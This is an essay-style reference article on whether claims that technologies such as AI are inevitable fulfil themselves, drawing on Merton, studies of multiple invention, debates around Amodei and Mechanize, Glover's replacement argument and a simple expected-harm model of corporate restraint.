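# Inevitability arguments in technology and whether they fulfil themselves

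## What inevitability arguments claim and when a belief makes itself true

An inevitability argument is the claim that someone will build a technology whatever a given person, firm or country does. People usually offer it as a reason to go ahead, since if the technology is coming anyway, it is better that they build it than somebody worse. Versions of the argument appear in the histories of the atomic bomb, computer chips, social media and smartphones, and in recent years it has become common in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). Critics reply that the belief itself helps bring the technology about, because people who think nobody can stop it invest in it, race to finish it, or give up objecting.

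People argued that advanced AI was inevitable long before capable machines existed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay first presented at a NASA symposium, the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) held that people would create machines more intelligent than themselves and that nobody could prevent it. He wrote that automation brings such economic and military advantage that forbidding advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about AI's future, points out that Vinge had already declared the event inevitable in 1983, but without the argument about competition. Most people who later made the case for inevitability followed the 1993 version.

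### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Calling a technology inevitable can mean four things: that someone will build it some day, that someone will build it soon, that it will take the form its builders now have in mind, or that all this will happen whatever we do. A person can believe any one of these without the others.

The claim that a technology will arrive "some day" is weak. In *On Inevitability*, an essay against the belief that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is bound to come, Borretti (2026) notes that almost anything will happen over the entire future of humanity. Human extinction is inevitable in that sense, if only because of thermodynamics. "Soon" is a stronger claim, and Borretti suggests making people specify how soon by replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. If someone calls artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning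 AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) "5-inevitable", they will be proved wrong if it hasn't arrived within five years.

The form a technology takes is a separate question from whether it arrives. The political theorist Jodi Dean, in *The inevitability fetish*, asks whether Facebook or the iPhone was inevitable, and whether graphics cards for video games had to lead to advances in deep learning and then to a drive to scale up as fast as possible. Even Vinge, who thought the arrival of superhuman machines could not be prevented, held that people were free to set the initial conditions, so that some versions would be less hostile than others.

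Whether a technology will arrive "whatever we do" depends on who "we" are. One engineer who resigns probably changes nothing. A leading company that stops might delay the field by some months. If all the governments with the relevant factories on their soil acted together, they could delay almost anything that needs a factory. Showing that the engineer is powerless doesn't show that the governments are, though people often infer the second from the first.

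Borretti mainly objects to sliding from "eventually" to "now". Someone argues that in a million years some other intelligence will probably have overtaken ours, which may be true, and concludes that we should build superintelligent AI today. That doesn't follow, just as the certainty of dying some day is no reason to die today. The slide is easy to miss because people seldom state the long-run claim and the conclusion about today together. A speaker defends the long-run claim by appealing to natural selection or the physics of computation, and the listener applies the same certainty to this year's decision.

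Borretti also denies the near-term claim, arguing that frontier AI is too concentrated to be inevitable. By Borretti's count, two companies in one city lead the field, they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, and the few people able to do the work keep moving among the same firms. Only the United States and China are in the race. Adding Google DeepMind would not change the point much. If so few organisations can advance the technology, a few governments could slow it, though they may not want to, and the concentration may not last. Borretti contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which even North Korea built, but North Korea did so some sixty years after the first bombs.

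### Amodei's case that slowing AI is untenable

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI that states the argument unusually fully. Near the end, he calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He gives four premises. First, the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computing power, so its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, or perhaps once they had learned to control fire. Second, if one company does not build it, rivals will do so nearly as fast. Third, authoritarian states would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law. Fourth, nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt on those states,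 given how much money and military power is at stake.

The simple recipe supports only the claim that someone will build powerful AI some day. People controlled fire for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built a computer, so an outcome can be inevitable long before it happens, and its timing can still vary enormously. The conclusion about slowing therefore depends mainly on the points about rival firms, authoritarian states and the lack of enforcement. These widen the "we" step by step, from one company to all companies in democratic countries to the whole world, as a careful version of the argument should. The word "nearly" matters, though, because if rivals are a few months behind, a company that abstains still has a small effect, a delay of a few months.

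Amodei's next paragraph qualifies the word "untenable". He sees a path to "a slight moderation" in which democracies deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, then use the resulting lead to build more carefully. A common legal framework would restrain the race among companies at home. In a footnote he adds that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". So even if AI is simple to build, the chips and equipment it requires are scarce enough that one group of countries can withhold them from another. Amodei can consistently believe in denying a rival chips and have no hope of enforcing a treaty on it. He has therefore ruled out a worldwide halt by consent, but not slower progress, which he himself called for later in 2026.

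In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not discuss building the capacity to slow down in case the situation calls for it. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei felt unable to say so in public. The objection points to a way the argument could be self-fulfilling. Beliefs about AI don't change how well a recipe of data and computation works, but they can affect whether any means of enforcement exists. People who are sure that enforcement is hopeless will not spend years on inspection methods or treaties, so the means will remain absent. Amodei accepts that beliefs can work this way in another case. Early in the essay, he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

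None of this requires technological determinism. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism* gives that theory two parts: technical development follows a predictable path beyond cultural or political influence, and the technology then organises society in ways that further its own development. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable*, treats the talk about AI as the latest form of this view. Determinism fits Amodei's line about transistors and fire, and evidence that separate inventors often reach the same device at about the same time would lend it some support. But it fits the rest of his case badly, because there rival firms and hostile states push the technology forward for reasons that include what each expects the others to do. Dean suspects that determinism is often a cover for a belief about human nature, namely that people who can gain power by building something will build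 it.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the idea its name. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) wrote that such a prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation" and comes true because people act on it. His example is an invented bank run in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent and well managed, but one Wednesday men from the local steel plant and mattress factory, who have heard that it is failing, queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it to rescue their own money, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed. The rumour could make a solvent bank fail because no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once.

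Merton's other short example is closer to technology. Two nations believe war between them is inevitable, so each arms itself in response to the other's preparations and mistakes the other's defensive moves for offensive ones. Their anticipation helps produce the war. In what Merton called "a reign of error", those who predicted the war then cite it as proof that they were right all along.

Biggs (2011), in the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightens Merton's concept by setting two conditions. The first is that somebody believes something is so, acts on the belief, and by acting makes it so. Biggs tests this by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different result. This test lets him drop Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the outset, which is hard to establish when the thing in question does not yet exist. The belief need only be arbitrary,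 in that another belief would have created another reality. The second condition is misapprehension, meaning that at least some of those involved must think their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they know this, so Biggs counts it as a convention and not as a prophecy.

Biggs gives three general reasons why people act on such beliefs before they have good evidence. The believer may have power or recognised expertise, so that nobody corrects the mistake. Waiting may do more harm than being wrong, as it does for a depositor who hears a rumour. Or someone may profit from spreading the belief. All three are easy to find around AI, where the technology's forecasters are often leading experts in it, fear coming second, and are raising money. These conditions make a self-fulfilling belief more likely, but they don't establish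 that there is one.

The research that Biggs reviews shows that beliefs can change outcomes, but it also gives good reason for caution about how often false beliefs make themselves true. When experimenters told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had unusual promise, those pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests under the most favourable conditions. Yet teachers' ordinary expectations mostly match their pupils' earlier results, so false beliefs have less room to affect results outside experiments. In a study of music downloads, researchers reversed the popularity rankings that users saw, and the worst songs became more popular, but over time the very best songs climbed back. Bank runs are the weakest example. Runs did force sound American banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but economic historians have found little sign that they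 often destroyed solvent ones. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived, so most of the frightened depositors at the failed banks were in effect right.

### A test, and three things that resemble self-fulfilment

Four things have to be true before a belief in inevitability counts as having fulfilled itself:

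1. People whose conduct mattered held the belief.
2. The belief changed what they did.
3. What they did produced the outcome.
4. The outcome would not have come without the belief.

The list deliberately omits misapprehension, because an executive who says that rivals force everyone to race may understand exactly how the race sustains itself, and the race is still real. Under Biggs's stricter definition, which requires misapprehension, this case would be closer to the convention of keeping left on the road. His condition is still useful for asking whether the outcome would change if everyone involved saw how their own conduct was producing it.

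The answer to the last item also depends on which sense of "inevitable" is meant. If a belief brings forward by ten years a technology that would have been developed anyway, the belief caused its early arrival but not its eventual existence. Laws and institutions may be much less prepared for the technology ten years early. A belief could likewise change the form a technology takes without being the reason it exists.

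A correct forecast can look just like a self-fulfilling one, because in both cases people believed something and it happened. Merton's example is Halley's comet, which follows the same orbit whatever astronomers predict. Likewise, a technology forecaster may have judged the costs and incentives correctly, and the device would have appeared even without the forecast. Since nobody can rerun history, the best evidence usually comes from comparing firms or countries in similar positions that held different beliefs, or one firm before and after its beliefs changed.

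Merton used the term "suicidal" prophecies for predictions that fail because they change how people behave. For example, a warning that a dangerous machine is about to arrive can frighten people into blocking it, which is often what those who issue the warning hope will happen.

The hardest case to recognise is the pretext, a belief that people cite for doing what they already wanted to do. Biggs raises this doubt about Merton's main example. Merton argued that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they thought them less intelligent, and that the denial then produced the poor results that seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that the belief rationalised hatred and fear. He asks whether whites who came to think otherwise, with everything else unchanged, would have paid for equal schools. The matching question for technology is whether a company that stopped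 believing in inevitability would stop building. Eisikovits observes that AI companies make their living from adoption and so have an obvious interest in the technology seeming inevitable. A company that expects enormous profits also has little need of a belief in inevitability as a reason to build.

A speaker can use a claim as a pretext while listeners sincerely believe it and act on it. Biggs allows for this with the example of a politician who cynically provokes another state while the public sincerely believes that the other side struck first. Similarly, a founder might privately think that governments could halt AI tomorrow but tell investors and legislators the opposite, and they then act on it. Each case therefore has to be examined separately to establish whose belief changed whose conduct.

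### The charge that AI's inevitability is self-made

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and a prominent critic of social media, said on the podcast The Diary of a CEO in November 2025 that if everyone building AI and every investor funding it believes it is inevitable, that "co-creates the inevitability" (*We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, transcript by The Singju Post, 2025). He described builders who cut corners on safety because they fear that someone with worse values will get there first. His evidence about their state of mind is thin. It includes a friend's account of interviews with unnamed people at the top of AI companies, who resorted to determinism when pressed about their motives. Harris himself expects AGI to arrive, though he would not say when. He objects mostly to the race to build it and to the kind of AI that a race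 produces.

Dean proposes a mechanism that could be checked, which is that the claim of inevitability helps technology executives raise money. They must persuade investors to put billions into products whose uses remain unsettled. Without the claim, she argues, they would not get the data, computing power and energy to build what they say is inevitable, "which makes it less inevitable". This is plausible because an investor who thinks a technology is certain to arrive worries less about backing a dead end. But investors also want to know which firm will profit, and believing in inevitability does not help them work that out. Dean offers no evidence on how much less money executives would have raised if they had merely called AI likely and lucrative. She also separates three messages inside the claim, of which only the first is a prediction: you can't stop this, you shouldn't stop it, and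 you should build and spread it as fast as you can.

L. M. Sacasas, who writes the newsletter The Convivial Society, is more concerned with adoption than invention. In *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, he finds it curious that people who say they are sure AI will triumph use so much wealth and power to impose it. He cites Ohio State University, which mandated the use of AI, Purdue University, which made "AI competency" a graduation requirement, and software updates that add AI functions users didn't ask for. Once AI is everywhere, its presence looks like proof that resistance was pointless. The effort to impose AI is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because a company can be certain that AI will spread and still fight hard for its own share. The mandates are better evidence of changed conduct, because a student who needs AI competency to graduate will use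 AI whether or not she would have chosen it on its merits.

Sacasas also quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in the 1970s that the myth of inevitability is "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". The belief he describes is something between a cause and a pretext. An engineer already wants to build a machine, for the money or because it is interesting, but has moral doubts, and sets them aside by reasoning that someone else would build it anyway. If those doubts would otherwise have stopped the engineer, the belief changed what the engineer did, however convenient it was.

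The boldest version of the charge comes from two scholars, Fisher and Severini, who conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, though critical of the AI companies, offers an argument against this. It describes a system that would not let its leaders stop even if they wanted to, because employees would defect to competitors, valuations would collapse, investors would sue and China would continue. If that is right, a chief executive who stopped believing in inevitability would change very little alone. The beliefs of the employees, the investors and the Chinese government would still sustain the race, and Fisher and Severini would have to explain the conduct of those groups more than the chief executive's.

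## Whether inventions arrive no matter who makes them

If inventions arrived as soon as their prerequisites existed, no matter who worked on them, beliefs about inevitability would hardly matter. Those beliefs might lead executives to race and investors to invest more, but the technology would come at about the same time anyway. The best evidence for this view is that people working separately have often invented the same thing. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted nearly identical telephone designs to the US patent office. Bell got the patent and the fame, but without him, people would probably have had telephones only slightly later.

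### Lists of simultaneous inventions

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They drew mostly on histories of science, so the list is heavy with astronomy, mathematics and physics, but it also includes the telegraph, the sewing machine and the typewriter. Merton, who also named the self-fulfilling prophecy, called such cases "multiples" and discoveries that only one person made "singletons". Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that people had been noticing multiples, and forgetting that others had noticed them, for at least a century and a half.

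The time between rival discoveries varies widely. Ogburn and Thomas listed four people who discovered sunspots in 1611 and two who discovered oxygen in 1774. They also paired Newton's inverse-square law of 1666 with Halley's of 1684, and Mendel's 1865 work on heredity with that of three botanists in 1900. For the principle of hydrostatics they named Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries apart. A gap that long supports the claim that somebody will eventually make a discovery, but not the claim that one inventor's absence would cause only a short delay. Even the short gaps depend on what counts as the discovery. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on parallel discovery, puts the rival processes for making aluminium by electrolysis about a month apart, whereas Ogburn and Thomas dated three versions to 1885, 1886 and 1887.

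Merton hypothesized that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so it is the singletons that need explaining. One of his examples, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes, comes close to a natural experiment. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, as if he had never made them, and other scientists made them again.

We can't work out how common multiples are from a list of them, because nobody knows how many inventions the compilers passed over. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to avoid this problem in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's general timeline of historic inventions and looked for rivals to each. He counted anyone who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, seriously tried to build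 the invention, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found at least one rival for 105 inventions, or 55%. For 72, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or came close. The shares varied little between decades or between electrical, chemical, mechanical and other kinds of invention.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley puts the share much higher. He writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that separate teams invented almost every one at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often began with an accident. Potter's lower figure is probably the better guide because he did not choose his inventions for having rivals, but he admits that it depends on many judgement calls. For instance, he could not decide whether Gray had seriously tried to build a telephone or had only described one.

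### How often ordinary researchers get overtaken

Among ordinary discoveries, multiples are much rarer. The economist Matt Clancy reviews the measurements in *How common is independent discovery?* The cleanest come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. Two economists, Hill and Stein, could therefore see when separate teams had worked on the same protein without knowing each other's results. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implies a similar rate of about 2.5% per project.

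Patent records suggest a far lower rate of double invention. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else had filed first, and the patent office held a special proceeding when two parties claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications. Even if every case involved a true double invention, the cases would equal only about 0.02% of successful applications.

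Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If *p* is the probability that someone else publishes it in any given year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is (1 − *p*)^20. That chance is 67% when *p* is 2% and 54% when *p* is 3%. It falls to 12% when *p* is 10%, which Clancy thinks possible for an important idea. The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, though it may well rise as related discoveries are made.

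There is good evidence that important ideas attract more rivals. Hill and Stein used facts available before the work began to estimate how many citations each protein structure would bring. The most promising proteins drew far more teams, and the most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. This extra competition probably explains most of the difference between Potter's 55% and the few per cent in ordinary research. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge would survive the loss of particular researchers, but many of the smaller discoveries that build on it would not. The discoveries most likely to be lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

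Wars have also cut scientists off from each other's work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists cut the share of their citations that went to the other side by 85%. According to Clancy's account of a study of paper titles, the two camps' topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended, whereas they should have stayed similar if discovery followed a fixed course. The Cold War similarly separated Soviet and American mathematicians. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, when contact resumed and a Soviet mathematician helped him. Yet the flood of Soviet results after 1990 had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of mathematics, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important ideas.

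### What a rival inventor proves

When several people are close to the same invention, removing one of them delays it by roughly the time between when that person would have finished and when the next one does. This applies to many of the technologies that people care most about, so an inventor's private belief in inevitability often makes little difference to whether the invention exists a few years later.

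The beliefs of the whole field may still make a difference. Merton wrote that inevitability holds only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. One is that enough capable people are working on the problem. Records usually omit those who tried and failed, so we don't know how many attempts a discovery took. If funders cut the number of attempts, he warned, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He also thought that replacing one genius might take a considerable number of lesser scientists.

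Many people work on a problem partly because they expect that somebody can solve it and that the answer will be valuable. That belief is different from a belief in inevitability, but the two often go together, and both can fill a field with competitors. Bell's absence would have made little difference to the telephone because Gray was already working on it. But Gray might never have tried if everybody who understood electricity had thought that sending speech down a wire was hopeless.

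We also can't learn much from rival inventors about the form a technology takes. Carl Gustaf Patrik de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882 and Charles Parsons built one of a different type in 1884. Potter reasonably counts them as a multiple, and the difference doesn't matter if the question is only whether steam turbines were coming. But such a difference might be most of what matters to someone deciding which kind of AI to build.

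An invention that arrives twice can differ greatly in its scale, use and consequences. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but their script had thousands of characters, which made type expensive to cast and sort. In Europe the alphabet made type cheaper, and printing spread quickly.

A more basic weakness of all these counts is that they include only things that somebody eventually made. Potter avoided one kind of selection by not requiring his 190 inventions to have rivals, but they all succeeded and became famous. Nobody can list the useful devices that were possible in 1850 but that no one has thought of yet. There is also a bias the other way. Once the telephone is on sale, nobody spends years trying to invent it, so the records miss people who would have invented it later. Some of Potter's 85 inventions without a known rival might therefore have been made by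 someone else if their inventors had not made them first.

Long waits between when an invention becomes possible and when someone makes it are better evidence against inevitability. Another of Potter's essays, extracted in (Roughly) Daily, gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser. According to the historian Joan Bromberg, the scientific and technical elements of the maser had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes saw how to combine them. An idea can also come before anyone is able to build it. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea similar to the transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs filed its own patent, but he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. To judge whether an invention came late, we need to know when it became possible, which is often hard to establish.

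### Mechanize and its critics

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all jobs, make the boldest recent use of this evidence. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers only delay the water.

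Their first argument is simultaneous invention. Besides the telephone, they cite the jet engine. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran theirs within about a month of each other in 1937. They also infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Their second argument is that isolated societies arrive at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army.

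Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, calls this outlook "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. In *Technocalvinism*, he offers the wheel as a counterexample. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that the region had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago finds this inadequate, since people can push wheelbarrows and the Incas, farther south, had llamas. Whether or not he is right, the case shows that a society can have an idea for centuries without putting it to its most obvious use. It is weaker evidence against the claim that useful technologies eventually spread, because the Spanish later brought wheeled transport to Mexico.

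Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim when discussing technologies that people have restrained. They say governments could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, whereas nobody can forgo a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that its benefits would take decades or centuries to appear and that one generation of abstention proves little.

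Drago objects that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology arrived because it offered a decisive advantage, or failed to arrive because it didn't. This is a fair objection to the founders' treatment of cloning, since they set no date by which its continued absence would count against them. But the narrower thesis can still be tested, because people can often judge in advance whether a technology has substitutes and how much its owner would gain, and then see whether it arrives.

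The claim about order is harder to defend. Drago points out that governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and that the United States reached the Moon long before ordinary economic incentives would have taken anyone there. AI also benefited from such choices. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when it could have kept the research secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, funded by donors who expected no financial return. People also had to pay for the computing power that Barnett and colleagues treat as a condition for GPT-4. Perhaps others would have made similar choices a few years later, but what the founders call a "delay" may be enough to change which technologies arrive first.

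Other critics of Mechanize argue that small groups and chance events redirect history too often for its course to be fixed. Their main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Had he followed protocol, the result might have been nuclear war. On this view, a few decisions at critical moments outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. That is true of wars, and a nuclear war would certainly have changed the history of technology. But Petrov did not decide whether anyone would invent something, and the evidence from multiples suggests that inventors are easier to replace than duty officers. The argument would be stronger with a case in which one person's choice kept a valuable and widely sought technology from appearing for decades. Petrov's case better supports the claim that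 individuals can affect how a technology is used, since he may have kept people from firing nuclear missiles but could not have prevented their invention.

### What a forecast of transformative AI has to establish

The history of invention can support a prediction about AI only if AI resembles the inventions in the record. According to Fisher and Severini, justifying the belief that AI capable of transforming society is on the way requires showing three things: that intelligence outside biology is possible and we could recognise it, that technology develops in much the same way over long periods, and that progress will continue exponentially. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable, and not just likely, has to be certain of all three.

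On the third point, Fisher and Severini suggest that growth accelerates if each advance makes the next one easier, but stalls if obstacles multiply faster than people can overcome them. They cite an estimate that research productivity has been halving about every thirteen years, so sustaining the same rate of progress takes ever more researchers. Some of the sceptics' forecasts have also failed. Theodore Modis, who believes that growth naturally levels off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

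AI has advanced so quickly since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 that their first requirement now looks much easier to meet. The third may be too strict. Someone who thinks AI that can do most jobs is only a few steps away doesn't need exponential progress to continue for ever, only long enough to take those steps.

The second requirement is the most difficult for an argument from multiples. Most of the inventors on the lists worked alone or in small groups, with equipment that many others could afford. Between 1786 and 1831, people in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts to build a mechanical reaper. With frontier AI as concentrated as Borretti describes, there are fewer independent attempts, and each depends on continued funding. But the few companies involved are trying very hard, and they employ far more people than any Victorian inventor did.

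### Copying a leader and inventing independently

Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for vulcanising rubber, which makes it stronger and more elastic. Their case resembles Bell and Gray's, but Hancock apparently began his process only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how Goodyear had made it. Potter tried to exclude from his count cases where the second inventor depended on the first, because without the first there might have been no invention at all.

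The same problem arises when a rival AI company matches a leading model within months, because a follower can learn a great deal from a leader without stealing anything. It learns that such a model is possible, which may be the most valuable information for a company about to spend a fortune on training one. It may also read the leader's published research, study its product or hire its staff. The rival's speed therefore does not prove that restraint by the leader would be pointless, although people often take it as proof. The leader's success can even help the follower attract investment. Drago traces the AI investment boom to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which he says most people inside the company did not expect to succeed.

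Suppose a follower reaches the leader's level after six months. Then the leader can't keep a capability to itself for long, and closing the leading company today would not remove the capability from the world. But we still don't know how long the follower would have taken if the leader had stopped a year earlier. It might have taken six months or three years, because it would have had to find a method itself and persuade investors that one existed.

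One way to separate the two possibilities is to check whether a follower started the decisive work before the leader revealed its results. If so, copying can't be the whole explanation. Gray is a good case because he filed on the same day as Bell. Another is to check whether followers ever overtake the leader. When the lead keeps changing hands, several companies have shown that they can advance the field, so losing any one of them shouldn't slow progress much. But if the same company always goes first, the field could slow down considerably without it, even if the others always catch up quickly.

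Even companies that never copy each other may depend on the same beliefs. Two companies might secretly develop the same technique in the same month because their investors had read the same forecasts and both companies had hired from the same small group of researchers. Either company could then drop out without much effect on when the technique arrived, but both might stop if the investors lost confidence.

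## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Someone who thinks a technology is dangerous may still build it, reasoning that others will if they don't. This replacement argument assumes that someone else would do the same work and that the outcome would be no better than if the original builder had done it. Refraining would then achieve nothing, so the builder may as well take the salary, profit or credit. A stronger version adds that the replacement would be less careful. In that case refraining would do harm, and a conscientious person ought to build the technology first.

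The stronger form of the argument recommends building the technology rather than only excusing it, and it requires more to be true. The builder has to be more careful than its rivals and stay that way under pressure from them. The builder also has to displace them to some extent, because a careful company doesn't remove less careful ones from a race just by joining it.

### Glover's weapons scientist

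The excuse is much older than AI. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover argues that if this excuses him, it excuses almost any wicked act, even contract killing, since someone will always be willing to do it. Few people take the argument seriously when it is applied to a hired killer, but anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will struggle to explain what is wrong with it.

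People also make a different excuse, that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have qualms, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit does any villager perceptible harm, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts, as a fraction of the harm that many such acts do together. By the same reasoning, an engineer who brings a dangerous AI model forward by an hour is responsible for that hour. This doesn't answer the weapons scientist, whose claim that someone else would do his share doesn't depend on the share being small.

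Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute him either. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a fair version of the question must describe the circumstances fully. Here, that means asking what would happen if every qualified biologist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it. Again, it would make no difference. Leaving out what others will do can also be dangerous. A country that disarms because it would be good for all countries to do so may be destroyed if no others disarm.

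Glover finds better objections in the side effects of the scientist's choice. If the scientist refuses the job, he can look for useful work, which the other applicants may care less about. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and plans to work as slowly as he can get away with, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover concedes that these effects won't always be enough, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to accept.

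An act can have the side effect of leading others to do the same. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Glover calls these processes spirals and warns that we often can't tell where one will begin or how fast it will go. If scientists began to refuse weapons work, each refusal might make the next one easier, until it was no longer true that someone else would take the job.

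People who dislike this kind of accounting may prefer what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by the principle but doubts that it is right, because others may suffer as a result of their refusal to take part in wrongdoing.

Glover also considers the worry that his own approach would be disastrous if everyone adopted it. According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), the danger is that people would rationalise terrible behaviour with specious arguments that it makes no difference. Glover replies in part that a moral view can consistently require its followers to practise it in secret. This reply is little help with the replacement argument, because that argument is already public and founders who stand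 to make a fortune can adopt it whenever they like.

### What restraint is worth when replacement is likely

Suppose a technology does 10 units of harm a year for ten years, or 100 units in all. If a firm refrains from building it, there is a 90% chance that another firm takes its place after half a year, and a 10% chance that nobody does. The technology goes out of use on the same date either way. If nobody steps in, refraining avoids all 100 units. If somebody does, it avoids half a year's harm, or 5 units. The expected saving is

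0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 units.

Although another firm will very probably step in, refraining avoids about a seventh of the harm. More than two-thirds of that reduction comes from the small chance that nobody steps in. In general, refraining avoids *h*[(1 − *p*)*T* + *pd*] of harm, where *h* is the harm per year, *T* the number of years, *p* the chance of replacement and *d* the delay in years.

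| Chance of replacement | Delay | Expected harm avoided, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 years | 28 |
| 90% | 6 months | 14.5 |
| 99% | 6 months | 6 |
| 99% | 1 month | 1.8 |

Declining to build a technology prevents almost no harm only if someone else is almost certain to build it almost immediately. If the chance of that is 99% and the delay would be one month, a firm could reasonably decide that some modest benefit of going ahead outweighs the harm it would prevent by declining.

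The expected saving also depends on the fixed end date. If the technology would instead do harm for ten years after it arrived, a late start would postpone the harm without reducing it, and the expected saving would fall to 10 units. The delay might still be valuable if people used the time to prepare.

The result can reverse if the rival is more harmful than the careful firm. Suppose the rival would do 12 units of harm a year. If the careful firm refrains, the expected harm is 0.9 × 9.5 × 12 = 102.6 units, slightly more than the 100 it would have done itself. Refraining increases expected harm once the rival is more than about 17% more harmful, which helps to explain why the stronger form appeals to people who worry about AI.

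But this assumes that the careful firm keeps the rival out. If the rival goes ahead anyway and the careful firm takes half its market, harm falls from 12 units a year to 11, or from 120 to 110 over the ten years. If competition between the two also makes the technology arrive a year earlier, 11 years of harm at 11 units a year comes to 121 units, slightly more than if the careful firm had stayed out.

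### True of each firm, false of all of them

Suppose ten firms could build the technology. If one refrains, each of the other nine has a 23% chance of stepping in, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.77^9, or about 90%. Every firm can therefore say truthfully that another would probably take its place, even though each of the others is reluctant. If all ten refrain, nobody is left to step in, and they avoid the whole 100 units.

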